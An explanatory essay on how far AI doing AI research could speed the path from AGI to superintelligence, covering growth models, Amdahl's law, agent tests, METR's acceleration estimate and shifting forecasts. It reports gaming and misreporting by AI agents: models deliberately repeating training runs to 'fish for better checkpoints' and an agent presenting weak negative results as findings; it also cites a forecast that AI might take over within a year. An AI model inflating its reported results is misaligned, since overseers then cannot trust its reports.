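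Economists who model research use formulas like this one:

growth rate of S = c · R / S^β

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. When S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R also doubles. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1−β), so each doubling of S takes less time than the one before if β is below 1, and more time if β is above 1.

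The next table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on β. In every case, the first doubling takes three months, and ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

| β | How much harder each doubling makes the next | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 days | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 3 months | 30 months |
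| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 14 months | 6 years |

In the top two rows, growth is hyperbolic, so S would become infinite at a definite date if the formula held forever, which it won't. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems normally slows long before such a date and follows an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research, which has only just started.

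They also explain why early data can't settle the question. Suppose AI's contribution to research grows by 50% a year. If research gets 40% harder each year, progress will be about twice as fast after ten years. If it gets 60% harder each year, progress will be about half as fast. After one year the two cases differ by only 14%, which would be very hard to detect because AI progress is so noisy.

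### The part of the work that stays slow

The formula assumes that AI speeds up every part of research, but some parts involve waiting. A training run may take weeks even if a very capable AI designed it.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is four years of ordinary progress away when AGI arrives. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, those four years shrink to about five months. Now suppose that a fifth of the work can't go any faster. That fifth takes almost ten months by itself, so the human-level period lasts at least that long even if the AI does everything else instantly. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

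total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that can't shrink, and k is the speed-up on the rest. With s at a fifth and k at ten, the total speed-up is 3.6 and the period lasts about 13 months. If s stays at a fifth, the total speed-up can't exceed five, however large k is.

A good estimate of s would therefore be very useful, but nobody has one. Epoch AI has started by dividing the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But s depends on how much time the tasks take, not how many there are, so one task that takes up half the schedule matters more than thirty that each take an afternoon.

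The slow part can also shrink. In the example, the fifth of the work that stays slow takes about 70% of the 13 months, so a company would have a strong reason to shorten it. It could try ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early, or buy more chips and run experiments side by side. These methods don't help much when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

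### What agents can do on their own

OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents finish without help doubled between March and October 2026, and that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

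That answer implies a modest speed-up. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is only a survey answer, and agents could be worth more to some teams. But these researchers use the tools heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

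A task that lasts a few hours is a small part of a research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

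The agent did all the engineering without human help, and both sets of authors firmly rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported weak negative results as real findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. It finished with hours to spare and more than half of its budget for model use unspent, although it had never judged the paper good enough to accept in its own reviews.

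The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same failures on one of the papers.

Epoch AI's test measured a gain in performance, so it did not require human taste. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The human technique teaches a model from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, or about four months on one chip, and had no internet access.

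Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already had access to.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their notes show that the repetition was deliberate. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). A company that used such agents would need someone to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time they saved.

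These results seem to count against the idea that AI will soon run AI research by itself, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI can speed the research up. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that added up, with only a few breakthroughs among them. An agent with poor judgment but good engineering skills can find small changes, especially when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have already beaten human experts, including making a small language model train faster. The models in both tests are also a few releases old.

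### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

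The estimate depends a good deal on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in speed. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

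METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check that 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it was confidential and could help other companies go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely agreed with METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and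 that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison.

Still, a twofold speed-up is more than many specialists expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Anthropic had treated two years of progress in one year as the threshold for much stronger security and monitoring, and said in August that it had not reached that threshold.

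Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Other measures of this kind have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produced per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

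Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would mean. Anthropic's AI would have to be as useful to the company as giving every technical employee four hours of working time, at full energy, for each hour that passes, including hours spent in meetings. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

Amdahl's law gives a rough way to compare the polls with METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If it also makes individual work 12 times as fast, about half of the original time must go on things that AI doesn't speed up, and no further improvement in individual work could make progress much more than twice as fast. If the polls are exaggerated and individuals really work only three times as fast, the part AI doesn't speed up is only about a third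 of the original time, and progress could become three times as fast. So the less AI helps each employee today, the more it may be able to speed up the company later. This calculation is crude because the employees compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR's comparison period already included some.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms, and saw no evidence of a serious one. It had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

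A constant twofold speed-up would turn four years of ordinary progress into two, which is still a substantial human-level period. The period would shrink to a few months only if the speed-up kept growing.

### Forecasts that depend on the loop

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI that does AI research ends the human-level period in well under a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The period would last much longer if AI were not speeding up the research.

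The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario, has since changed its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gives 2034 as the new model's date for superintelligence. In spring, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for coding earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now expected that by mid-2028, instead of late 2029, an AI company would prefer losing all its human software engineers to losing its AI ones. A summer update changed little.

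The forecast dates changed a lot after METR's report. In an update of 10 November 2026, all its authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. If both happen in 2027, AI will go from beating people at AI research to beating them at nearly everything within months.

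Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains that people expect the gap to be so small because a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build the rest. This is the same feedback loop, so the forecast for the gap is only as reliable as the assumptions about β and s. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have overreacted.

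Christiano's change of mind is more surprising, because in 2018 he expected weaker AI to transform the economy first. Mowshowitz reports that in talks and an interview with Patel this November, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until developers are much better at securing AI and making it do what they intend.

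Christiano was describing a risk, so his warning can be reasonable even if no takeover happens. But his new forecast fits badly with his old one. He expected world output to double over four years first. That doubling shows no sign of starting, and if it started today, it wouldn't finish until the end of 2030. If AI took over in 2027, it would do so in an economy that still looked fairly ordinary, as Yudkowsky predicted in their debate. Christiano could still be right that capability improves continuously.

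Patel has also changed his view. He was among the most prominent people arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back for years, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Most of the forecasters who moved the same way in the same fortnight were reacting to a single report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's estimate is too high, they will all have made the same mistake. The AI Futures Project's dates for its most advanced milestones have shifted by six years or more in eleven months, which suggests that nobody should be very confident in the latest ones. Mowshowitz explains the shift less flatteringly, saying that people should have believed what the companies were already saying about their own progress.

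Naam, who sees a growing gap between the forecasts and real work, draws the opposite conclusion from company data. He and METR can both be right about the facts, because they measured different things. Naam measured the length of task an agent can finish alone, using figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had published nothing comparable. METR measured how fast a whole company improves its models, mostly with AI as an assistant. An agent that fails at most day-long tasks can still save its user several hours a day.

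### Other routes and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and research by AI is only one of them. Developers could also scale up an AGI with more computing power, find a new approach to AI, or combine large numbers of AI systems into a collective far more capable than any member. All four could happen at once.

Their growth estimates show how far AI might advance even if the loop is weak. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be about a thousand times greater by the end of the decade. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a given AI task about fourfold a year. Computing that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford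 now, such as the computing behind the mathematical results of 2026.

Cheaper AI also means more copies, and enough well-organised human-level copies could count as a superintelligence. Nobody knows how well such a collective would work. Human organisations tend to get less out of each person as they grow, and copies of one model may or may not have the same problem.

Any of the routes could also run into obstacles. Each tenfold increase in compute may add only the same amount of capability as the last, in which case a company needs exponential growth in compute just to progress steadily. Good training data may run out, although models could generate more by acting in simulations or in the world. More capable systems may need so much computing power that companies can run only a few of them, and research has to compete with paying customers for chips. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible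 that current methods will reach their limits by 2030, and equally possible that nothing major will get in the way before then.

Some of these obstacles matter more to the feedback loop than others. A shortage of chips slows experiments, which more AI researchers can't speed up. A shortage of data might be a research problem that AI could help solve. If current methods hit a limit, someone would have to invent a new approach, the kind of work agents did worst at in this year's tests.

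Genewein and colleagues think it may be more accurate to expect AGI to bring a series of transformations than one great change to which the world then adjusts. The transformations would come as AI produces breakthroughs in one field of science or technology after another. On this view, mathematics might change beyond recognition while progress in medicine is still held up by clinical trials. Each change would give people new tools for bringing about the next.

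That would make the human-level period hard to recognise while it was happening. Each of several upheavals might seem at the time to be the arrival of superintelligence, even though AI could still fall short of a large organisation of experts at some important kinds of work. If AI progress kept accelerating, the upheavals would also come closer together, leaving people less time to adjust to each one.

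### Whether reading more would speed up the research

No human researcher has time to read the record of every experiment their company has ever run, including the failures that nobody wrote up, but an AI doing AI research could, in principle.

The cost of having an AI read a company's research records wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If 1,000 researchers each wrote 5,000 tokens of notes and results a day, they would produce 1.25 billion tokens in a working year, which Gemini 4 Neon could read once for $3,750. That is about a sixth of what one of OpenAI's heavier users spends on agents in a day. But the records would fill 1,250 context windows, so the AI would have to search them or work from summaries, and would need to recognise which old results mattered.

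If it could do that, the benefit might be large, because it would shorten the part of research that is hardest to speed up. Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, but a researcher who knows that someone tried the same thing two years ago can skip it. In the earlier example, a fifth of the work can't go any faster and takes almost ten months. If the AI learned from the record that half of those experiments were unnecessary, that part would take less than five months. Some of the gain would come only once, though, because after the AI had read the whole archive, it could learn new things only as fast as new experiments finished.

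Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect. The nearest evidence comes from the two tests of automated research, and it isn't encouraging. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper that described the human technique, but it still couldn't match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had apparently memorised details of the paper during training, also fell short. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could read anything on the web but made little real use of the literature. Other AI systems reviewed their work and pointed out many of the flaws the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings.

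The models in these cases made poor use of information that should have helped them. But a published paper differs from a company's private archive, from which an AI would mostly learn what not to try. A proper test would give the same agent the same research question and budget twice, once with the archive and once without it. OpenAI and Anthropic could run that test with records they already have.
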